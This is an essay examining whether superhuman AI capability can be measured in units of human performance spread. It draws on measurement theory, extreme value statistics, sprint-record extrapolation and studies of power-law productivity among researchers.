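# Can superhuman capability be measured in units of human performance spread?

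## What it would mean to measure beyond the best human

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than any human, but definitions rarely quantify "far". Beating the world champion is enough to show that a chess program is superhuman, whether it wins narrowly or never loses. Forecasters who try to estimate when superintelligence will arrive, and how soon it would follow AI that merely equals the best people, also want to measure how far a system exceeds the best human. One proposal is to measure that distance in units based on how much people differ in their performance of the same task.

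The *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, simulates how AI systems might take over AI research and then speed up their own improvement. It defines two milestones in unusually explicit terms, each by doubling a gap in human performance. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the top human researcher at an AI project by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. "Artificial superintelligence" exceeds the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, such a system could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that level. The group's earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, issued in April 2025 as part of AI 2027, already used the doubled gap for the researcher but described superintelligence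 only as "vastly better" than the best human.

Other definitions use rank. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses percentiles. A percentile is the share of a group that a given performance equals or beats. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th (called "Virtuoso" in the first version). A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. This top level has no upper limit, so it includes both the chess program Stockfish, which Morris and colleagues place there, and any program that could only just beat every living player.

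Google DeepMind's later work still compares AI systems with people, but against a different standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of the sample each system beats. The paper also considers a stricter test, matching the best person in the sample, and notes in a footnote that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This problem, a side issue in the paper, is central to a definition that uses the best human as one end of its scale.

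*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The paper fixes the year because better tools and textbooks make people more capable, so human performance changes over time. This standard is much higher than the performance of the best individual, but it is still a pass-or-fail threshold.

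### What a distance needs

"Twice the gap" is a definite quantity only after someone has chosen a task, a measure of performance on it, a reference group, and a unit of spread. The choice of reference group matters because it determines the median and the best human, and the fastest member of a running club is seldom the fastest person in the country. The scale must also remain meaningful above the best human's score.

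Choosing the reference group is already a problem. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence using the median professional there would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained professionally for the task. The group sensibly chose this so that the bar wouldn't depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are. But nobody can observe this hypothetical population, and the wording doesn't make entirely clear whether the best human comes from it or from the real one.

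The usual unit of spread is the standard deviation (SD), which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the height of adult men, the SD is roughly seven centimetres. Heights follow the bell curve (the normal distribution) fairly closely, so nearly all men are within three SDs of the mean. The SD works well for height because no single man can shift it much.

Book sales behave differently. They are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a few cases can account for much of the total. Suppose nine authors sell 1,000 copies each and a tenth sells a million. The mean is 100,900 copies, the SD is 299,700, and the bestselling author is exactly three SDs above the mean. If she sold ten million instead, she would still be exactly three SDs above the mean, because her extra sales would raise both the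 mean and the SD. The best-to-median gap, the unit in the AI Futures definitions, has the opposite weakness. The change in that one author's sales would raise it from 999,000 copies to 9,999,000.

### Scales that carry differences and scales that do not

The last requirement, a scale that keeps its meaning, is an old subject in psychology. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, so any relabelling that preserves the order works equally well. On an interval scale, differences also count. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale,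 such as length or weight, has a true zero, so "twice as long" or "twice as heavy" means the same thing in any unit.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's principle that one should use only statistics that remain valid after a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another, such as from inches to centimetres. The median remains valid under any change that preserves order, in the sense that the same person stays in the middle, but the SD and the gap between the best and the median do not remain valid under every such change.

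Statisticians have disputed the scheme for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, arguing that this ignores both early criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Their objection is a good argument against forbidding averages of ranked data, and Stevens himself conceded that such "illegal" statistics often lead to fruitful results. But it doesn't justify a definition of superintelligence whose threshold moves when someone relabels the scores, because two people could then apply the same wording to the same machine and reach opposite verdicts.

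A 100-metre race shows how far the threshold can move. If the median member of a group runs it in 20 seconds and the best member runs it in 10, what would a runner have to do to exceed the best by twice the best-to-median gap?

| Measure of the same runs | Median | Best | Best plus twice the gap | 100 m time required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 s | 10 s | −10 s | impossible |
| Speed | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 s |
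| Logarithm of speed | log 5 | log 10 | log 40 | 2.5 s |

Measured in seconds, the threshold would require the runner to finish ten seconds before the start. Measured in metres per second, it would require a 5-second sprint. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, the best runner is one doubling above the median, so the threshold is two further doublings up, at 40 metres per second. All three scales rank the runners identically. Stevens's types can't determine which to use, because seconds and metres per second are both ratio scales. Someone has to decide which measure of performance matters before calculating the threshold, and the AI Futures milestones, as worded in the main text, don't specify one.

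It can still make sense to measure performance beyond the human range. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres in a second, and we can easily say how much faster that is than the fastest sprinter. Once we choose speed as the measure, we can also state the car's lead in SDs of human running speed, however large the number, without implying that a person could ever run that fast. Cognitive work mostly lacks a unit like the metre, which applies equally well within and beyond the human range.

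### Score, ability and value

Sprinting is also an unusually easy case because a runner's time is very nearly the thing people care about. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes two steps in any measurement of skill, from the score to the ability behind it, and from that ability to whatever we want to know. Both steps can be rough if we only want a ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But both steps must be almost exact to measure how far apart the pupils are, so these scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better.

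No one disputes that Zinedine Zidane was a better footballer than the average professional, or that the average professional is better than a child in a playground. But according to the essay, Zidane did not run ten times faster than other professionals or kick the ball ten times harder. The greatest players lead by a little on the qualities a coach can measure, but by orders of magnitude in championships and lifetime earnings. Small advantages may compound into a large difference in ability, or the difference in ability may stay small while the sport gives most of its prizes to the winners. Nobody has a scale of footballing ability that would show which explanation is right.

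In research, too, a scientist's score on a test of experimental design, the skill behind that score, and the value of the resulting discoveries are different quantities. A system could be well past "twice the gap" on one and far short of it on another. The AI Futures Project separates skill from value in its model. It places an AI system's research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results) relative to that of human researchers, and uses a separate estimate of how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one.

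### What an IQ point measures

IQ is the most familiar attempt to put a mental ability on a scale with a unit. In the classical procedure, testers add up each person's correct answers, rank the totals, and convert each rank to a percentile. They then convert the percentile to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of the population gets 115, whatever their raw total was.

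The result is a scale of rarity. About one person in 44 scores 130 or more, one in 740 reaches 145, and one in 32,000 reaches 160. These figures follow from the bell curve alone and would be the same for any ability scored this way. The bell shape is not evidence about how ability is distributed, because testers produce it by converting people's ranks into positions on a bell curve. They would get the same shape even if the underlying ability were as lopsided as book sales.

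Sources disagree about whether the steps between IQ scores are equal. Riot IQ, which makes an IQ test, holds that they are, so the difference in intelligence between 80 and 90 is the same as between 110 and 120. Stevens more cautiously described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". The y-axis essay argues that the steps are equal by stipulation, which seems right for the classical procedure. Suppose the median person, at IQ 100, answers 25 of 50 questions correctly, the person at 115 answers 31 and the person at 130 answers 40. The IQ steps are equal, but the steps in questions are 6 and 9, and nothing in the data shows which of the two scales tracks intelligence. Newer tests fit a statistical model to the individual answers, but the assumption is then part of the model. There is no such dispute about ratios. Even Riot IQ rejects the idea that a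 person with an IQ of 140 is twice as smart as one with 70, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Some people in online debates about AI rely on such a ratio, although its value depends on an arbitrary choice of test scale. They argue that intelligence is close to normally distributed, so in a population the size of humanity the top person should stand about 6.4 SDs above the average, which makes that person only a little more than twice as intelligent as the average one. They conclude that the human range is narrow and a machine could cross it quickly. The 6.4 is about right for a bell curve, where it corresponds to one person in 13 billion. The "twice" presumably comes from adding 6.4 times 15 to the mean of 100, which gives 196, or 202 on tests that use an SD of 16, and dividing by 100. If the testers had chosen a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the same person would score 1,140 and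 seem 2.3 times as intelligent as the average. With a mean of 1,000 and an SD of 15 the ratio would be 1.1, and with a mean of zero it would be undefined. The premise that intelligence is normally distributed is no better, because testers scale the scores to fit a bell curve.

Better evidence for a similar conclusion comes from human capacities that have a true zero, such as running speed. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of a thousand on such capacities and found that the best often outdid the worst by a factor of only two or three. This is evidence that people are built much alike, but it concerns component abilities, which are as weak a guide to intelligence as Zidane's running speed is to his football. A person who can repeat ten digits is not therefore 10/7 as intelligent as one who can repeat seven. People who claim instead that a chess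 champion is a hundred times further from the median player than the median player is from a beginner also haven't said what scale they are using.

The AI Futures Project's own method for doubling the gap turns out to be the IQ procedure, extended past the last living person. A footnote to the model sets it out. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the real reference group, for instance by sampling from "parallel Earths". Find the percentile of the AI system within that imagined population. Look up that percentile on a bell curve to get a number of SDs, *s*. The system is a superintelligent AI researcher when

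*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × (*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)).

The median human is at zero by construction, so the condition reduces to *s*(AI) = 3 × *s*(top human). This condition has the considerable advantage of depending only on rank, which resolves the puzzle of the sprinters because seconds, speeds and logarithms all give the same answer.

The drawback is that the distance now measures rarity, at levels far beyond any real population. If the top researcher is the best of a hundred, at about 2.3 SDs, the machine must be at 7.0 SDs, a level that one imagined researcher in 700 billion would reach. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, the requirement becomes 9.3 SDs, or about one in 10<sup>20</sup>, which is roughly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. No data on real researchers can show what someone that rare could do. Human biology may also set a hard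 limit on the ability. In that case, no one on any parallel Earth exceeds the limit, so every system past it beats 100% of the imagined population, and the formula returns infinity whether the system exceeds the limit by a little or a lot.

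## What probability theory says about distance from the best human

The best human score is the maximum of a group of scores, and extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave. If *n* people's scores are independent draws from one distribution, how far the best score tends to lie above the middle of the distribution depends on *n* and on the upper tail, which describes rare high scores.

Two hypothetical tasks show how much the tail matters. On the first, performance is lognormal, so the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. The median score is 1 and the 99.9th percentile is 3.7, a figure taken from expert estimates about AI researchers. The log scores therefore have a mean of 0. Their SD is 1.308/3.09, or 0.423, because the natural logarithm of 3.7 is 1.308 and the 99.9th percentile of a bell curve lies 3.09 SDs above its mean. On the second task, performance follows a power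 law, so the share of people who score above *x* falls as *x*<sup>−α</sup>. With α at 2 and the median again at 1, that share is 1/(2*x*²).

### How the best score grows with the group

*Extremes and Records* (2019) estimates the typical best of *n* people as the level above which one would expect to find exactly one person. This level is the value of *x* for which the share of people above *x* equals 1/*n*.

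For a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1, the share above a large *x* is close to e<sup>−*x*²/2</sup>/(*x*√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/*n* and taking logarithms gives

*x*²/2 + ln(*x*√(2π)) = ln *n*.

The first term grows much faster than the second, so *x* is roughly √(2 ln *n*). *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) derives the same formula with a correction term, which matters for groups of realistic size. For a million people, the rough formula gives 5.3 SDs, while the exact level is 4.75.

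The logarithms of lognormal scores follow the bell curve, so the best of *n* scores is about e<sup>σ√(2 ln *n*)</sup>, where σ is the SD of the logs. For the power law, setting 1/(2*x*²) equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = √(*n*/2). In general, the best score from a power law with tail exponent α grows as *n*<sup>1/α</sup>.

| Typical best score | 1,000 people | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in SDs above the mean | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
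| Lognormal example | 3.7 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 22 | 707 | 22,400 |

Under the bell curve, each thousandfold increase in group size raises the best score by less than the one before. Under the lognormal, the first increase doubles the best score and the next raises it by about 70%. Under the power law, every increase multiplies the best score by 32.

The median and the 99.9th percentile aren't enough to choose between these curves. A power law with α of 4.75 has the same median (1) and 99.9th percentile (3.7) as the lognormal, but its typical best of a million is 15.8, about twice the lognormal's 7.5.

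*Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* found that, for several common distributions, the expected best performance in a group rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size, by about 0.7 SDs for each tenfold increase. For a bell curve, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds about that much. Applied to chess, the rule came very close to the observed differences between countries and between men and women. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women and attributed 96% of the gap to the larger number of men who play. Knapp disputed that calculation in 2010 and put the share at about two thirds. Even on the lower figure, much of the gap between the two groups' best players reflects how many people play.

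A definition that mentions "the best human" depends on how many people are being compared. If a profession grows a thousandfold while the distribution of ability among its members stays the same, its best member will be better than before, and further above the unchanged median.

The gap also depends on luck. In nine groups out of ten, the actual best of 1,000 would fall between 3.2 and 5.2 in the lognormal example, and between 13 and 99 under the power law. Majumdar and colleagues show that as a group grows, the uncertainty about its best score shrinks under a bell curve, in proportion to 1/√(2 ln *n*), so the best score in a large group is fairly predictable. Under a power law, the uncertainty grows as fast as the best score itself.

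### A standard deviation that never settles

The variance is the square of the SD, and computing it requires the average of *x*², where *x* is a person's score. Under a power law, the density of people near a high score *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, so their contribution to that average is proportional to *x*² times this, or *x*<sup>1−α</sup>. The sum of these contributions over all high scores is finite if α is above 2 and infinite if α is 2 or less. *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) lists power laws with α of 2 or less among the distributions for which the classical central limit theorem fails. Statisticians normally rely on this theorem to treat an average over many people as approximately bell-shaped, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

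Any real group still has an SD, since it has finitely many members with finite scores, but the SD doesn't converge to a fixed value as the group grows. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) derives its growth rate for distributions with power-law tails. The best of *n* scores is of order *n*<sup>1/α</sup>, and its square, *n*<sup>2/α</sup>, dominates the sum of all the squares. Dividing that sum by *n* and taking the square root gives an SD that grows as *n*<sup>1/α − 1/2</sup>. A thousandfold larger group has an SD about three times as large if α is 1.5, and about 32 times as large if α is 1.

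When α is exactly 2, the exponent is zero and the growth is only logarithmic. In the power-law example, the SD of a typical group is about 1.5 for 1,000 people, 2.4 for a million and 3.0 for a billion. Someone with data on a few thousand people could easily miss such a slow increase.

Infinite variance also makes the sample variance "fluctuate wildly from sample to sample", according to *Beware the Gini Index!* (2021). *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that SDs measured in small samples from such distributions tend to be too low, because most small samples contain none of the rare huge values. If the SD of a small group of researchers were too low for this reason, everyone outside the group would look further away than they are.

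In a group of *n* people, nobody can be more than √(*n* − 1) SDs above the group's own mean, however high their score. That is why the bestselling author in a group of ten stayed at exactly three SDs when her sales went from one million to ten million. When α is below 2, the best score accounts for much of the SD, and the best person's distance from the mean in SDs is a sizeable fraction of this limit. It then depends more on the size of the group than on the person's performance.

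The lognormal has a finite SD, so it doesn't have this problem. In the example, its SD is 0.48 and its mean is 1.09. A heavy-tailed distribution makes the SD useless as a unit only if the tail is as heavy as that of a power law with α of 2 or less.

### The lead over second place

The gap between a group's best and second-best members shows how much a threshold set by the best depends on one person. If performance follows a bell curve, the expected gap shrinks as the group grows, roughly as 1/√(2 ln *n*) for *n* people. It is about 0.3 standard deviations among 1,000 people and 0.2 among a million.

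Under a power law, the winner's relative lead doesn't shrink as the group grows. Jordanova and Stehlík (2019), in *Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails*, derived the distribution of the ratio between any two ranked scores in a power-law sample. For first and second place, the logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with rate α, regardless of the sample size *n*. The median of that distribution is (ln 2)/α, so the median ratio is 2<sup>1/α</sup>. When α is 2, the winner beats the runner-up by at least 41% in half of all groups, whether they have a thousand members or a million. When α is 1, the median ratio is 2. *Generalized Rényi statistics* (2024) notes that, under suitable assumptions, the exponential pattern holds approximately for any distribution whose tail behaves like a power law, even if the rest of it doesn't.

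The lognormal distribution falls in between. In the example, the median ratio of the best score to the second-best is about 1.09 among 1,000 people and 1.06 among a million, but the lead in raw points grows because both scores are higher.

In the power-law example, the runner-up among 1,000 people is typically 29% below the best. If the best person retired, leaving a typical runner-up on top, the gap between the best and the median would fall by about 31%, even though the other 999 people and the machine had not changed.

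### Twice the gap in raw scores and in logarithms

In the lognormal example with 1,000 people, the median score is 1 and the best is 3.7, a gap of 2.7. A machine that exceeds the best human by twice that gap scores 3.7 + 5.4 = 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, the median is 0 and the best is ln 3.7, so the threshold is 3 ln 3.7, which corresponds to a raw score of 3.7³, or about 51. That is more than five times the first threshold, though the people and the wording of the definition are the same.

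| Reference group | Best human | Threshold, raw scale | Threshold, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 1,000 people | 3.7 | 9.1 | 51 |
| Lognormal, 1 million | 7.5 | 20 | 420 |
| Power law, 1,000 people | 22 | 65 | 11,200 |
| Power law, 1 million | 707 | 2,120 | 354 million |

On the raw scale, the threshold is a little less than three times the best score when the median is much smaller than the best score. On the log scale, with the median set at 1, the threshold is the cube of the best score, which triples any uncertainty in the log of that score. For the lognormal, the log-scale threshold would fall between about 33 and 139 in nine cases out of ten, depending on who happens to be in the group of 1,000.

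The number of SDs also depends on the scale. A score of 51 lies about 9 SDs above the mean in logs and about 100 SDs above it in raw units, and both figures are correct. But only the log figure can be converted to a frequency using a bell curve, because only the logs follow one. About one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would score that high. Treating the raw scores as a bell curve would wrongly make it one person in a number with more than 2,000 zeros.

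People often confuse these two readings. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a "Speed Quotient" for running, with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, which would put Usain Bolt at about 195 and a car at "10,000 or something". Such scores are a legitimate way to measure distance in SDs, and they mislead only when someone converts them to rarities.

### What survives a change of scale

The disagreement between 9.1 and 51 is an instance of a general rule. Replacing every score *x* with *a* + *bx*, where *b* is positive, multiplies every gap by *b*, so the ratio of any two gaps stays the same. Such a change only sets a new zero and a new unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a machine exceeded the best human by twice the best-to-median gap before the change, it still does afterwards. Any other monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the scores in order, stretches some gaps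 relative to others and so changes some ratios.

In the lognormal example, taking square roots of the scores before doubling the gap puts the threshold at about 14, and squaring them puts it at about 6.3. Taking reciprocals, which measures time per unit of work instead of work per unit of time, makes the threshold unreachable because the required time is negative, as in the sprinter example. Someone could place the threshold at any level above the best human's score of 3.7 by choosing a suitable power. The definition therefore rules out only machines that don't beat the best human, which everyone already agreed are not superhuman.

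Percentiles depend only on order, so monotone transformations don't change them. But they can't distinguish between machines that beat every human. In the group of 1,000, machines that score 4, 51 and a million all beat 100% of the people. The AI Futures Project's parallel Earths extend percentiles beyond the best human, but the score that corresponds to the required rarity then depends on the assumed tail. When the top human is the best of 1,000, the machine must match an imagined person who is one in about 10<sup>20</sup>. In the lognormal example, that person scores 51, which is exactly the log-scale threshold because taking logs turns the distribution into a bell curve. In the power-law example, a person that rare scores more than seven billion.

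Whether human performance is heavy-tailed also depends on the scale. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) classifies both the lognormal and the power law as heavy-tailed. Taking logarithms removes the heavy tail from both. The lognormal becomes normal, and the power law becomes exponential, with an SD of 1/α, which is finite for every α. Jordanova and Stehlík base their proof on the fact that the logarithm of a power law is exponential. Conversely, exponentiating a normally distributed variable produces a heavy tail.

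We can't say whether research ability is heavy-tailed until we choose a way to measure it. Citations and money have natural units, so which distribution fits them is an empirical question. But if we know a latent ability only through rankings, it has no natural unit, and the same rankings are consistent with both a heavy-tailed distribution and a bell curve.

### Four possible repairs

One fix is to measure spread by the gap between two percentiles, such as the median and the 90th, instead of by the SD or the distance to the best human. *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) notes that percentiles converge as a sample grows, even when the variance is infinite. In the power-law example, the gap from the median to the 90th percentile is 1.24 in any large group, while the SD tends to rise as the group grows.

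*Beware the Gini Index!* argues that any summary insensitive to extremes describes a heavy-tailed distribution badly, because the extremes are a large part of what there is to describe. That is a fair objection to a summary, but a unit of length needs to stay the same over time, and a quantile gap does. Using a quantile gap does not settle the choice of scale, though. In the lognormal example, a score of 51 is 69 of these gaps above the median in raw units but about seven in logs.

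Another repair is to use logarithms throughout. This makes the SD finite for every power law, and it suits quantities best compared by ratio, such as speed or output per hour. But logarithms require a true zero, so they make no sense for IQ points, and they are undefined for a researcher with no publications. Using them also involves a judgment about value, since going from 1 to 2 then counts as much as going from 50 to 100. In the lognormal example, that judgment moves the bar from 9.1 to 51. A definition could reasonably use log units if it states them explicitly and includes a reason for counting equal ratios as equal steps.

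A definition could also fix the reference group, for example as the 1,000 people who held a certain job on a certain date. The result would then no longer depend on a changing headcount, which in the lognormal example makes a difference of a factor of two on the raw scale and eight on the log scale. Luck would still matter, because the best of those 1,000 might be a once-in-a-century talent or merely good. Using a high percentile of a large stated population instead of the actual best person would reduce that problem, but the machine would no longer be compared with the best human. The AI Futures Project's imagined population of trained SAT-takers also fixes the headcount, though nobody can observe that population.

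### Extrapolating from athletic records

The remaining fix is to estimate the tail from data. This relies on a theorem, set out by Majumdar and colleagues, that the suitably rescaled maximum of a large sample of independent draws can follow only three types of limiting law. One type arises from power-law tails, another from tails that fall faster but have no upper limit, and the third from many distributions with a hard upper limit. A single number, the extreme value index, distinguishes them. It is positive for power laws (where it equals 1/α), zero for the normal and the lognormal, and negative for the third type. Estimating the index from the top few per cent of a sample should therefore show how the tail continues beyond the best person so far, and where it ends, if it does.

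Einmahl and He (2025) applied the method to sprinting in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*. They collected up to five annual best times per athlete from 5,618 men and 2,528 women between 1991 and 2023, and converted the times to average speeds. The index was negative, about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, which implies a top speed. With an index of −0.20, the fastest speeds should, in theory, fall on a straight line when plotted against their rank raised to the power 0.20. Extending the line to a rank of zero gives the top speed.

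Einmahl and He estimate the limit for men at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's world record. Their lower bound, with 95% confidence, is 9.49 seconds. For women, they estimate a limit of 10.34 seconds, with a lower bound of 10.20 seconds. The women's record is 10.49 seconds.

Earlier estimates of the limit for men were faster. In a news release about work by Einmahl and Jan Magnus, Tilburg University announced a limit of 9.29 seconds, based on the personal bests of 970 runners. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, with data up to June 2008, estimated 9.51. Over nearly two decades, the estimated limit became 0.27 seconds slower while the world record improved. The error may be small in SDs or best-to-median gaps, but the 9.29 estimate left room to improve the record of the time by almost half a second, and the latest estimate leaves room to improve Bolt's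 by 0.02 seconds.

The marathon prediction was less accurate. The same news release said that male runners could improve on the record, then 2:04:55, by no more than 49 seconds. Haile Gebrselassie beat that limit in September 2008 with 2:03:59. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) lists the current record as Sabastian Sawe's 1:59:30, run in London in April 2026, which is more than four and a half minutes faster than that limit.

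In the method's defence, its limits were never meant to be permanent. The abstract of *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006) says that the estimates show what is possible "given today's knowledge", equipment and drug laws. Running shoes changed a good deal after 2017, when Nike released its Vaporfly. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) also used extreme value theory but took the new shoes into account. It estimated that the chance of an official marathon under two hours would pass 10% only by 2025, and Sawe's run in 2026 fits that forecast reasonably well. But Gebrselassie beat the 2006 paper's limit in 2008, before the new shoes existed, and a limit that lasts two years is not much use as a fixed point for measuring machines.

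Once a model includes a trend, its answer depends heavily on which trend. Mabe and Smith (2025), in *Is Ruth Chepngetich's Marathon World Record Valid?*, estimated the best possible women's time at the 2024 Chicago Marathon from the ten fastest times in each earlier race since 1998. The limit was just over 2:13 with no trend, 2:12:33 with a steady trend, and 2:07:15 with a trend that steepened after 2016. Chepngetich won in 2:09:56, fast enough for some commentators to suspect doping. Her time was impossible under the first two point estimates, but almost three minutes slower than the third. With uncertainty included, the steady-trend model gave a probability of about 1% for a winning time under 2:10. The model with the steepening trend fitted the earlier races significantly better, but the steady trend was also highly significant, and a forecaster who stopped there would have set the limit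 more than two minutes too slow.

Running is close to the best case for this kind of extrapolation because it has thousands of precisely timed performances on a scale that everyone accepts. Majumdar and colleagues note that even in simulations, maxima approach their limiting distributions so slowly that the distributions are hard to see. Data on cognitive work are usually sparser, and the performances of people who share teachers, tools and ideas are not independent draws.

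Even a successful extrapolation would only estimate where human performance ends, while a definition of superintelligence requires measuring how far past that limit a machine has gone. The limit itself is the same under any monotone transformation, so 9.56 seconds can equally be recorded as a speed of 37.7 kilometres per hour. But the distance past it depends on the scale chosen.

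## Studies of how human output is distributed

Most skilled work has no direct measure like a race time, so researchers usually estimate how much people differ by counting things such as published articles or award nominations. For decades, workplace psychologists assumed that performance follows a bell curve, which would make the SD as good a unit for work as it is for height. But if performance follows a power law with α of 2 or less, the SD doesn't converge as more people are measured, so it can't serve as a stable unit.

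### The case for a power law

In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis challenged the assumption that individual performance is normally distributed, using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They left out people whose only measure was a supervisor's rating, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. Such ratings look normal however the workers' performance is distributed because, as with IQ scores, the scoring method imposes that shape.

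In their largest study, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields had published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. For each field, they fitted a bell curve and a power law and compared the two with the chi-square statistic. To compute it, you sort people into bins by score, take the difference between the actual and expected number in each bin, square it, divide by the expected number, and add up the results. A lower total means a better fit. The power law fit better in all 54 research fields, all 42 samples of entertainers, and 31 of the 42 samples of politicians, whose performance was measured by how many times they had won office or how long they had served.

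The average chi-square misfit in the research fields was 23,888 for the power law and more than 44 trillion for the bell curve. The second figure is so large mostly because of how chi-square is calculated. It divides by the number of people expected in each bin, and a bell curve predicts almost nobody far out in the tail. If the curve predicts a hundred-millionth of a person in some bin, a single person there adds about a hundred million to the total.

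The raw counts are better evidence. The 25,006 researchers in agriculture averaged 1.91 articles, with an SD of 2.54. A bell curve with those values would put about 35 of them more than three SDs above the mean, which is 9.5 articles, but 460 researchers had ten or more. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, while a bell curve would put five above that level.

The bell curve is clearly wrong for these counts, but it was the only alternative tested against the power law, and it could hardly have fit better. Everyone in the research data had at least one article, since that was how they got into the data, while the bell curve fitted to agriculture gives 23% of researchers fewer than zero articles. Almost any lopsided curve would have fit better than the bell curve. The result therefore doesn't show that the variance is infinite, which O'Boyle and Aguinis list as typical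 of power laws.

The agriculture figures are evidence against a pure power law. A power law that starts at one article and puts 460 of 25,006 researchers at ten or more has an α of about 1.7, which is low enough for the SD to grow without limit as the group gets larger. In a group of 25,006, the SD would typically be between four and five. The actual SD is 2.54, so the most prolific researchers seem to publish less than a power law predicts.

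### Behaviour, counts and samples of stars

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 with seven conditions that a measure must meet before we can infer anything from it about the distribution of performance. They argued that counts of rare achievements and samples of only top performers create skew of their own, and both effects are easy to reproduce.

A sample of top performers, such as award nominees, can look nearly exponential even when the population it came from is normal. In the top 10% of a normally distributed population, the median member is 0.36 SDs above the cutoff, and the member at the group's own 90th percentile is 1.04 SDs above it, or 2.9 times as far. The same ratio is 3.3 in an exponential distribution, where each equal step up the scale reduces the number of people above it by the same factor.

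Counting articles can also produce a skewed distribution. Suppose that all researchers in agriculture were equally good and published at random at the same average rate, and that we kept only those with at least one article. If we set the rate to match the actual average of 1.91 articles, about three quarters of them would have one or two articles, and the rest would form a tail to the right. But we would expect only about 0.1 researchers to reach ten articles, and 460 did. Chance can therefore explain much of the skew near the bottom but almost none of it at the top. The prolific researchers must have differed from the rest in some way, though not necessarily in skill. They may have had more time or funding. Having more co-authors could also have raised their counts, because O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every co-author full credit for an article.

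Beck and colleagues concluded that performance is normally distributed when the measure is suitable. One of their examples was the number of publications by untenured workplace psychologists in research-oriented departments. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley offer another explanation for that result in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017). Such departments tend to dismiss people who publish too little, so those who remain resemble each other. If this explains the result, selection can sometimes produce a normal distribution, although it can also distort one.

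The two sides also defined performance differently. Beck and colleagues meant what employees do, while O'Boyle and Aguinis meant the results. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) quotes Beck and colleagues as agreeing that the 2012 data depart vastly from normality, and from then on uses "productivity" for results. The distinction removes most of the contradiction, because people whose behaviour differs in a roughly normal way could still produce very lopsided results. It doesn't settle whether a definition of superintelligence should use behaviour or results.

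### Seven curves instead of two

Aguinis and colleagues expanded the data to 229 samples covering about 625,000 people in total, including bank tellers, call-centre staff and factory workers. They found power laws more often in complex jobs with a lot of autonomy, and in occupations where past success makes further output easier. A travel agent, for example, spends less effort on a repeat customer than on a new one. Power laws were less common in jobs that cap output at a low level. But the analysis described every sample by a power-law exponent, and Joo and colleagues, two of whom had worked on it, objected that this presupposes a power law.

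Joo and colleagues then analysed the same 229 samples with seven candidate curves. For each sample, they compared all 21 pairs of curves and rejected a curve if the data were significantly less probable under it than under another. When several curves remained, they first dropped any that only added a parameter to another remaining curve, and then dropped the more flexible curves, which can take on more shapes.

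| Curve | Samples won | Share | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponential cutoff | 113 | 49% | finite |
| Exponential | 58 | 25% | finite |
| Lognormal | 13 | 6% | finite |
| Normal | 11 | 5% | finite |
| Weibull | 8 | 3% | finite |
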